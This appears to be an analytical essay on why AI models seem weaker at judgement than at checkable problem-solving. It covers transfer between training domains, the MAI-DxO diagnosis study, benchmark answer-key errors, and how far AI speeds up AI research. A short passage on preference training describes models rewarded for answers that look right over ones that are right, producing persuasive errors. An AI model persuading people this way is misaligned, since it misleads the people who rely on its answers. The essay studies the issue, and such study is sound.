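| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

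The open-ended scores are percentages of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Training on checked mathematics produced 45% of the improvement that conversation training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. If developers kept training mainly on mathematics, carry-over this large would keep improving open-ended ability even as the gap widened.

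Training on more questions with checkable answers did not help much on the open-ended tests. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained from the same base on 46 times as many of these questions, scored 30.3 and 65.0.

Conversation training improved the models' mathematics almost exactly as much as mathematics training did, without ever using a correct answer. If the same is true of frontier models, the usual explanation that verifiable rewards make them good at mathematics is wrong. It probably isn't true of them to the same extent. The models tested were small, and a few hours of training may mostly have brought out abilities they already had from reading text. A model of people's preferences also seems unlikely to reliably find the one bad step in a research-level proof.

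Part of the carry-over in the other direction may come from the model learning to answer at all, since before training it won only 4.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less carry-over when training started from models that could already follow instructions. It compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on a set of tests that included law, finance and medicine.

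Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, using mathematics for one, code for another and a mixture of other subjects for the third. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own area. However, the copy trained on other subjects got worse even at knowledge-heavy tests, such as those in law and medicine. Since direct training didn't help with these tests, the failure of mathematics training to help is only weak evidence against transfer. Eight of the 18 existing models had also scored lower in their own areas after training, so the method was unreliable even there.

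The legal and medical questions also have right answers. Hu and colleagues found that gains may not reach other checkable tasks that need a different kind of reasoning, which is a separate problem from having no way to check answers.

In other experiments too, training in one area improved only some of the others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four areas raised a small model's mathematics score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores mostly improved only with training in those areas. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other areas helped with mathematics, code and science but hardly helped with logic, simulation and tables. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), puzzle training helped with mathematics but not with code. But *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that logic training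 raised scores on graph problems by 9.1%.

Mathematical ability may improve with almost any further training because the models' earlier training data contained so much mathematics. If so, mathematics would be a poor guide to how easily gains spread to judgement. These experiments also measure conversation and questions with known answers. None of them tests whether training on checkable tasks affects how well a model chooses between two database designs or two research proposals.

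### The 15 puzzle

Uneven ability can also arise in models trained without rewards. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only to imitate solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model used the same basic design as ChatGPT but was not trained on human language.

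Each training example described the starting board in 16 symbols, one for each tile and one for the empty square, followed by the numbers of the tiles to slide, in order, and a full stop. Bhatia used an algorithm to solve a million random boards and trained the model to predict the next symbol. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 out of 3,000, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. The model can't have memorised these solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements.

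Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would most likely include none. The model had therefore probably never practised starting from an easy board.

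Yet the model had seen nearly finished boards a million times, because every solution passes through them. It played the last moves correctly when it reached such a position from a scrambled board, but it failed when given the same position at the start. The model could use the right moves only at the end of a longer solution, so it had learned something less general than a person who can finish the puzzle from anywhere.

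A puzzle with a fixed goal requires no judgement, and adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure. Frontier models are also trained on far more varied material, but a similar imbalance in that material could affect their judgement. People publish finished proofs and working programs much more often than the ideas they dropped and their reasons for dropping them. A model trained to imitate what people publish would have many examples of carrying out a plan to learn from, and few of deciding against one.

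Training with rewards doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. In *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning on easy versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, mostly did not learn to solve harder ones. The training method does seem to matter, though. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better outside mathematics than models trained to copy worked solutions.

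### What developers choose to train

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that coding agents have made dramatic progress partly because tests provide a clear reward, and partly because businesses value the work, so developers assign more of their staff to it. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes an April 2026 talk in which he said that users depend on "whatever they happen to put into the mix", where "they" are the developers and "the mix" is their training data.

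Karpathy gave the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributed the improvement to the data its developer had added to training. Chess was just as checkable before, so checkability can't explain the improvement. He also complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a hundred thousand lines of code and yet advise him to walk to a car wash, where he would need his car. A program could check the answer to that question instantly, but presumably nobody had trained the model on errands of that sort. The WeirdML result also suggests that a model's abilities depend on what it was trained on, not just on what can be checked.

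The order in which a developer trains a model on different kinds of data can also change how uneven its abilities are. When Yin and colleagues followed conversation training with mathematics training, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score barely changed. When they trained on mathematics first and conversation second, the model got its best mathematics score, 83.2, and kept most of its gains on open-ended tasks.

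The two parts of Karpathy's explanation, commercial value and ease of checking, are hard to separate because they usually apply to the same work. Work that is valuable but hard to check would be a better test. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but would still lose to the best human at selling business software. Selling software is very lucrative, so if models stay poor at it, low commercial value can't be the reason.

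### Weaker generalisation than in people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a more pessimistic diagnosis: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in her Yale Review essay and connects the problem with how models learn. People look for information, act on the world and care about what happens, while a model in its first stage of training only predicts the next word. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell still holds that AI doesn't think or reason as people do.

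This view explains why people have better judgement despite getting so little feedback, which the verifiable-reward argument does not. An engineer who makes two large design decisions a year sees 30 outcomes in 15 years, many of them hard to interpret because of changes in staff or budget. Yin and colleagues' small model received more than 61,000 marks in three hours. If 30 noisy outcomes are enough to make a good engineer, a shortage of marks can't be the whole reason that models choose badly. People must also be learning more from each case, or learning from something else.

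People also learn from other things, such as colleagues' stories and years of ordinary life before their first job, so the comparison doesn't prove that they generalise better from the same evidence. Bhatia's model clearly generalises poorly, but it is tiny, and frontier models now prove theorems whose proofs were not in any model's training data. Perhaps frontier models generalise well within mathematics but badly from mathematics to other subjects, which would fit the mixed results on carry-over.

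### Missing context and missing consequences

Models may also judge badly because they lack context that their human colleagues have. In late 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that outside coding, missing context and trouble with particular tasks, such as operating a computer, were holding models back more than a lack of intelligence. This was his opinion, not a test result, but it is plausible for design choices, which can depend on things a team knows but hasn't written down. For example, the team may know that one customer always asks for exceptions to the billing rules. Experienced people need such knowledge too. METR's contractors, for instance, took many times longer than maintainers to make the same fixes.

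A model may lack context because nobody supplied it or because the model wasn't there to acquire it. In the October 2025 interview that Mowshowitz was discussing, Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or an intern. An intern who chose design A would still be there for the tenth change to the billing rules and would remember the trouble it caused. An agent normally finishes the task and keeps nothing from it unless somebody saves notes or trains a later model on the outcome.

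Models have second-hand experience, because engineers write a great deal about projects that went wrong. But engineers write mostly about spectacular failures, and seldom about a design that adds a day to a team's work each month.

### Training on approval

Developers also train models on tasks whose answers can't be verified, using people's preferences between answers. But a person comparing two designs has perhaps a few minutes, and the difference between them may take a year to show. Training can then reward an answer for looking right rather than for being right. Graders in the BCG study found AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive, even those that named the wrong brand, which illustrates how easily this could happen.

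The open-ended scores in the table above have the same weakness, because a reward model trained on preferences improved the answers and another model then judged them by preference. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the conversation-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, still above the mathematics-trained model's 8.9%. The ranking looks solid, but it doesn't show how much the substance of the answers improved.

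Human preferences evidently carry some information about correctness, since training on them raised mathematics scores on MATH500, where a wrong answer gets no credit however appealing it is. They probably carry less information about the problems a design will cause later, which the person giving the preference can't see.

### Predictions about context, data and scale

The explanations differ in what should happen to judgement if developers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

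| Explanation | More context | Graded judgement data | Greater scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap check | Little change | Large gains | Gap widens if training stays on checkable tasks |
| Developers' choice of data | Little change | Large gains where developers add data | Gains follow the data |
| Weaker generalisation | Little change | Gains close to the training examples | Little change |
| Missing context | Gap mostly closes | Small gains | Small gains |
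| Little experience of consequences | Gains if it includes past outcomes | Gains if grades reflect outcomes | Little change |
| Training on approval | Little change | Gains from outcomes, persuasive errors from quick ratings | More persuasive errors |

Researchers have only partly tested the effect of context. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, full information raised pass rates sharply, but they had chosen tasks that were nearly impossible without it. In *TASTE*, the models and the researchers read the same proposals, and the researchers still chose better. A difference in context can't easily explain that result, unless context includes the researchers' unwritten knowledge of their field. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test for engineering, which is to give an agent a team's full history and see whether its design choices turn out better.

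Graded data does help. When Yin and colleagues raised the number of conversation prompts from 1,000 to 3,000 and then 5,000, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2, with no sign of levelling off, though the larger sets also meant more rounds of training. Most of the explanations predict some improvement, so where the gains stop matters more. The models trained on journal decisions and on asking about gaps both did best on tasks close to their training. This is roughly what weaker generalisation predicts, though some of the gains did carry over. Hardly anyone has outcome data for design choices, so the difference between grades from outcomes and grades from quick ratings remains untested there.

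The evidence on scale is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more than smaller ones in the areas they had trained on, but that gains in other areas increased less with size. Yin and colleagues found about the same gap between conversation training and mathematics training in a model twice the size. On *TASTE*, newer and stronger models were not reliably better. However, GPT-5.4 predicted citations nearly as well as a much smaller model trained for the purpose, and newer models improved at designing evaluations for METR. Frontier models differ from their predecessors in training data and methods as well as size, so these last two results may be due more to data and methods than to scale.

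## Whether the results show one general weakness

Most explanations of weak judgement assume that there is one weakness to explain. That assumption comes from an inference about several quite different tests:

1. Models score below experts on several tests of judgement.
2. Those tests measure a common ability.
3. Their answer keys track what is right.
4. The models and the people had comparable context and made comparable efforts.
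5. So models are weak at judgement in general.

The first premise is true of some tests, such as *TASTE*, in which models chose between research proposals. The next three are less certain, and a large medical study suggests the conclusion is too broad.

### Whether the tests measure one ability

If judgement is a single ability, a model that does well on one test of it should tend to do well on the others. Checking this requires many models that have taken the same tests. HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask about missing information, covered only four models, so at most four can be compared between it and any other test. Those four ranked differently on its database tasks and its software tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.2. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for its questions on the database tasks and the worst on the software tasks. With four models this could easily be chance,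 but it doesn't support the idea that judgement is a single ability.

A positive correlation wouldn't settle the matter either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critique of the scales people use for AI progress, points out that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, much as people's scores on different intelligence tests do. Two judgement tests could therefore correlate simply because stronger models do better at everything. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation,

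r₁₂.g = (r₁₂ − r₁g · r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two judgement tests, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with a measure of general ability. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.75 with general ability. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.5625) / 0.4375, or about 0.09, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from general ability.

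Correlations also measure only how models differ from one another, but the inference is about how they differ from people. If every model lacked the same part of judgement to the same degree, that lack would produce no correlation.

Training experiments may be more informative, because if one ability underlies the tests, training a model on one test should improve its results on the others. Training a model to ask better questions about databases also improved its questions about software, but not as much. Models trained on the decisions of management journals did much worse in other fields. These results fit several overlapping abilities better than a single one. However, neither experiment tested the more interesting kind of transfer, such as from asking good questions to picking good research ideas.

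### Errors in the answer key

The answer key for *TASTE* records the preferences of researchers who often disagreed with one another. Random errors in a key make good and bad judges look more alike. If a share q of the labels is right, and a judge picks the truly better option with probability a, the judge's expected score is

s = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If 80% of the labels were right, a perfect judge would score only 80%. The best model, which scored 60%, would really be right 67% of the time, and the researchers, who scored 77%, would be right 95% of the time. The true gap would be 28 points, not 17.

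Errors that experts share have the opposite effect. Suppose researchers as a group overrate ideas that sound new. Each of them will tend to agree with an answer key written by another researcher, and will score well without being any better at predicting which project would succeed. A model that didn't overrate those ideas would lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

### Context and effort

Some comparisons give people an advantage. In *TASTE*, for example, only the researchers could discuss the proposals with a colleague; the models could not. The time allowed can even reverse a result. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

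Those agents are now old, and current ones would probably keep up with experts for longer. But the comparison shows that describing a model as "below experts" is incomplete without the number of hours allowed. Judgement tests usually give people very little time, which may make the models look stronger by comparison.

### The MAI-DxO study

The best evidence against a general weakness comes from medicine. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the test used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and records of 325 emergency department admissions.

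| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If a test wasn't in the original case, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the documented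 one and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO gives one language model five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

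In one case, a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the system considered what poisons a patient could find in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, and the simulated patient admitted drinking some, for a total cost of $795. Nobody had listed hand sanitiser as an option, so this is a fair example of noticing a possibility as well as choosing between possibilities.

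Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, gives results with and without the panel on the difficult cases:

| Model | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

All three models beat the physicians' 36.1% even without the panel. But GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points with the panel, which presumably didn't add to its medical knowledge, so it had evidently not been using what it knew as well as it could. Nori and colleagues noticed something similar in o3, which tended to stick to its first impression and to order tests that seemed reasonable rather than the most informative ones. Some weak judgement may therefore come from a poor default way of working that a better procedure can correct. However, the panel added almost nothing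 on the emergency cases.

In the 2025 version, a configuration of MAI-DxO with a budget reached 79.9% accuracy for $2,396 per case, while the physicians' visits and tests cost an average of $2,963. This suggests that the AI system did not simply order every test available.

### Whether ordering tests is judgement

Ordering tests is judgement in that a doctor has no answer key when choosing a test and has to weigh its cost against the information it would give. But in the simulation the goal is fixed, each result arrives at once, and a program can mark the final diagnosis, so the task also resembles choosing a lemma in a proof.

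Suppose a patient has disease A with a probability of 70% and disease B with a probability of 30%, and a scan would show for certain which it is. Without the scan, a doctor who treats for A will be wrong 30% of the time. If L is the harm of treating the wrong disease and c is the full cost of the scan, including any risk to the patient, the scan is worthwhile when

0.3L > c.

The 30% is a prediction. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" narrowly, to mean deciding how large L and c are. In the simulation, c comes from a hospital's price list and L is the one mark lost for a wrong diagnosis, so the AI system never has to decide how much risk or pain a correct diagnosis is worth.

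The study therefore refutes the claim that models are worse than experts at every decision under uncertainty, but leaves open the narrower claim that they are worse when nobody has specified the goal. It also provides little evidence about whether models notice missing information without prompting, because the standard instructions in the 2025 version told them to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The agents in HiL-Bench, by contrast, had to realise for themselves that a request was incomplete.

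### What the simulation leaves out

None of the difficult published cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI system would find a disease that wasn't there. The emergency patients were also all ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Part of a general practitioner's skill is deciding that a headache needs no tests, and an AI system that searches hard for rare diseases might do badly at this.

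The Gatekeeper also answers promptly and in clinical language. Real patients forget things or misunderstand the question, and some tests hurt or take a week to produce results.

The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. In the *Science* study, those with no reference materials were right 22% of the time, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Textbooks and internet searches raised the figure to 36%. Letting them refer patients to specialists, as they normally would with cases this hard, would presumably have raised it further. In the 2025 version, the physicians could take as long as they liked but spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case, which is probably less than they would spend on a dying patient.

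MAI-DxO also stops at the diagnosis, but a study in *Science* in April 2026 covered treatment decisions as well. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at both diagnosing patients and managing their care. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Managing care involves weighing a treatment's harms against its benefits, so the result on managing care is closer to judgement in the narrow sense.

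The medical evidence is mixed. A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, as described by the medical market-research company M3 Global Research, found that models settled too early on one diagnosis when several remained possible. This may be compatible with the MAI-DxO results, because MAI-DxO uses a panel designed to correct that fault. Even within medicine, a model's judgement seems to depend on the procedure around it.

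### Facts and opinions as answer keys

In the tests with human baselines, models have tended to do better than people when the right answer depends on a fact and worse when it depends on people's opinions. This pattern bears on the third premise.

| Test | What decides the right answer | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments (*TasteVal*) | Measured results | Same result with 2.3 times less computing | Best human attempt |
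| Diagnosis, difficult cases | Documented diagnosis | 83% | 36% |
| Picking research proposals (*TASTE*) | A researcher's confident preference | 60% | 77% |
| Predicting journal tiers, without training | Editors' decisions | 31% | 36% |

One explanation is that experts are good at predicting one another, and that models would do better if the answer keys recorded what really worked. Another is that developers can train models on tasks with factual answers, so models are bound to be better at them. The four tests can't distinguish between these explanations. A fifth test could help if its answer were a fact that takes years to emerge, such as which of two designs cost less to maintain, because developers would have had little chance to train models on it.

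### The problem of matched difficulty

A model that beats experts on one task and loses to them on another may simply have met a harder second task. Lewis describes a standard formula for separating ability from difficulty, which Epoch AI uses in its capabilities index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of whoever takes the test, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates strong from weak. Here is an invented example with α set to 1.

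| | Problem-solving task | Judgement task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | 73% (C − D = 1) | 73% (C − D = 1) |
| Model's score | 88% (C − D = 2) | 27% (C − D = −1) |

Both groups of experts score 73%. If the groups are equally capable, the tasks are equally hard and the model seems three units weaker at judgement. Suppose instead that the researchers recruited ordinary professionals for the problem-solving task and leading specialists, who are two units more capable, for the judgement task. The judgement task would then be two units harder, and the model would be only one unit weaker at it.

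Real human baselines vary at least this much in kind. METR's hours come from people new to a project, MAI-DxO was compared with generalists, and *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt as its standard. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists.

Giving both tasks to the same people would help, but people's abilities are uneven too. No generalist can know every rare disease, so the physicians' 36% may reflect the limits of one person's memory more than how well they choose tests. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the answers and results that MAI-DxO had gathered. A large improvement in the doctors' diagnoses would mean that the AI system had chosen better questions, while little improvement would mean that its advantage was mostly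 knowledge.

The units in the example also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. So it is fairly safe to conclude that a model beats a given group at one task and loses to it at another, but much less safe to compare the sizes of the two gaps.

### Whether the unevenness will last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk published in November 2025, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at some important things. She gave four reasons. Some tasks are hard to verify, such as business strategy or arranging three children's summer camps. Some depend on context that nobody can paste into a model's input. A colleague who manages CSET's finances, for example, has to know which guidance documents are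 out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Other tasks involve people who are trying to trick the model, and others require physical work.

Only the first two reasons are mainly about judgement. A model could become an excellent judge of research ideas and still be easy to trick or unable to fix a machine. Toner would then be right about unevenness even though this gap had closed.

Toner contrasts this view with two common expectations. One is that companies will soon be able to use AI systems as "drop-in remote workers" without reorganising around them. The other is that once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at.

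Scores on tasks that call for judgement are rising, which gives the other side a reasonable case. Models' evaluation designs went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year, and the success rate on OpenAI's delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. Margondai and colleagues list several areas where people still have the advantage, but say that it has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark. They also cite GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compared models' work with that of experts in 44 occupations. Experts still won slightly more than half of the comparisons with the best 2025 model, but performance had roughly tripled in one model generation.

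Both sides could be right, because judgement can reach the level of experts without catching up with problem-solving. The model in the example above is one unit above experts at solving problems and two units below them at judging. If a year's progress adds three units to its problem-solving and two and a half to its judgement, it will be half a unit above experts at judging, but the gap between its two abilities will have grown from three units to three and a half.

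Coey suggests that people also disagree because some judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst. Someone who looks at MAI-DxO can make the opposite forecast from someone who looks at *TASTE*.

### What would count against each side

Toner's view is hard to refute because it sets no date and allows that AI may eventually surpass people at everything. Rising scores on hard-to-check tasks don't count against it, since Toner expects many of them to rise. It would be seriously weakened if new models reached expert level at such tasks within a few months of reaching it at checkable ones, particularly without training aimed at the hard-to-check tasks. An agent that took over CSET's finances as easily as a new employee would, without anyone building a special system for the job, would also be strong evidence against it.

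The strongest evidence against the gap closing would be several more generations of models that improve at mathematics and code but not at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* already shows some sign of this, although its scores are noisy. It would also be evidence against the gap closing if gains in judgement appeared only on tasks close to the training tasks, or disappeared once researchers marked decisions by their outcomes.

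In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate, a participant asked what would show that models were transferring skills better than expected. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that the consequences of errors matter, as well as how easy it is to collect training data. Narayanan had found tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. On this view, agents would have to do well where mistakes have serious consequences, not just in simulations.

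Microsoft's next trial of MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will be a partial test. Begeek reports that patients who agree will talk to the AI system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The patients will be real, and some will have vague complaints, but nobody will act on the system's advice, so its mistakes will still have no consequences.

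## How far weak judgement slows research done with AI

Agents at AI companies already do real research, so their weak judgement slows that research. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, the time this takes limits how much research can speed up, however quickly agents do the rest.

### The bottleneck argument

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend seven of them writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and three deciding what to try and what to conclude. If agents do the first kind of work ten times as fast, it takes 0.7 weeks and the whole project takes 3.7 weeks.

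The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If agents speed up a share p of the work s times, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

With p = 0.7 and s = 10, the speedup is 1 / 0.37, or 2.7. Even if the agents worked instantly, the three weeks of deciding would remain, so the project could go at most 3.3 times as fast. The 70% is only an example, and this limit depends heavily on it.

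| Share of work that agents speed up (p) | Speed-up when s = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Decisions now take up 81% of the shortened project. Doubling the agents' speed again would save less than two days, while making decisions twice as fast would save a week and a half. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

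### Whether the assumptions hold

The formula treats every decision as essential, but a quick experiment can sometimes replace one. In the earlier example of research proposals, one in 20 was useful and each took two weeks to test. Finding a useful one took 40 weeks on average when choosing at random, compared with 26 for someone as accurate as the researchers in *TASTE*. If agents cut each test to one working day, random choice takes 4 weeks and the better chooser takes 2.6. Good taste still saves about a third of the time, but a lab that chooses at random and has fast agents needs only 4 weeks, while a lab with good taste and no agents needs 26.

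This works only where agents can reduce the time or computing power a test needs. An experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month still takes a month when an agent writes the code. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A lab can run few experiments of that size, so it needs to choose them well.

More experiments also mean more results for people to read. If reviewing agents' work takes a fraction v of the project's original length, the speed-up becomes

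1 / ((1 − p) + p / s + v).

In the ten-week example, one week of reviewing lowers the speed-up from 2.7 to 2.1, and three weeks lower it to 1.5. Someone also has to identify the misleading results. If one idea in 20 works and a test wrongly passes 5% of the others, about half of the apparent successes are false.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who spent all day reviewing that much work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. The figure counts how long the agents ran, so time spent on failed attempts counts as much as time spent on useful ones, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes it as three days of research output. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours involved at least one human intervention. How much that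 slows research depends on how long each intervention takes. Suppose all tasks used to take equally long, and agents now finish half of them instantly but need a person's help with the rest. The work goes twice as fast if each intervention takes as long as the whole task used to, and 20 times as fast if it takes a tenth of that time.

The share p changes as well, because people reorganise their work around what agents do well. Some software developers told METR (2026) that they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had agents. If the team in the example moved to projects that already have a clear measure of success, p might rise to 90% and the speed-up to 5.3. The team would finish more projects, but they might be less worthwhile. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) tried to separate these effects by asking about both speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what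 the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable).

So the formula could overestimate or underestimate the speed-up. Reorganisation and tests that need few resources raise the maximum speed-up, while reviewing lowers the speed-up achieved. Finding out which effect is larger requires data from the companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

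The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

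METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. The switch to reasoning models could explain part of the acceleration instead. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's comparison period. If reasoning models improve 2.5 times as fast, the switch alone would make progress since October 2025 look about 1.5 times as fast as the comparison period's average, even if no researcher worked any faster.

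METR may have good evidence against the view that judgement limits research, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see the evidence most relevant to whether human judgement is holding research back. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to doubt confident forecasts based on bottlenecks.

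The index covers well-specified tasks. If AI had doubled how fast models get better at solving problems without improving their judgement, the index would still show the full doubling.

### What a doubling implies about researchers' time

A twofold speed-up is well below the ceiling of 3.3, but Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold.

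The argument starts with the two sources of progress in AI, more computing power for training and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

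Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Tripling progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much, then raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

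By Amdahl's law, these figures limit how much of researchers' work can still be going at its old speed. If their effective labour has grown ninefold, the work that AI hasn't sped up took up at most a ninth of their time before they used AI.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Growth in effective labour | Most that can remain at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 39% |
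| 1.4 (including other developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 2 (main estimate) | 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 3 (high end) | 5 | 25 | 4% |

(The table assumes that computing power and methods used to contribute equally, and leaves out the loss of easy discoveries.)

If METR's main estimate and Cotra's model are both right, judgement can't be 30% of research that AI has left untouched. Perhaps judgement never took that long, or experiments that are now easy to run have replaced much of it. Cotra describes researchers who think, read and type ten times as fast, which would mean that AI speeds up judgement too, even if people still make the final choice. If the estimate is 1.4 instead, people could be spending almost as long on judgement as they ever did.

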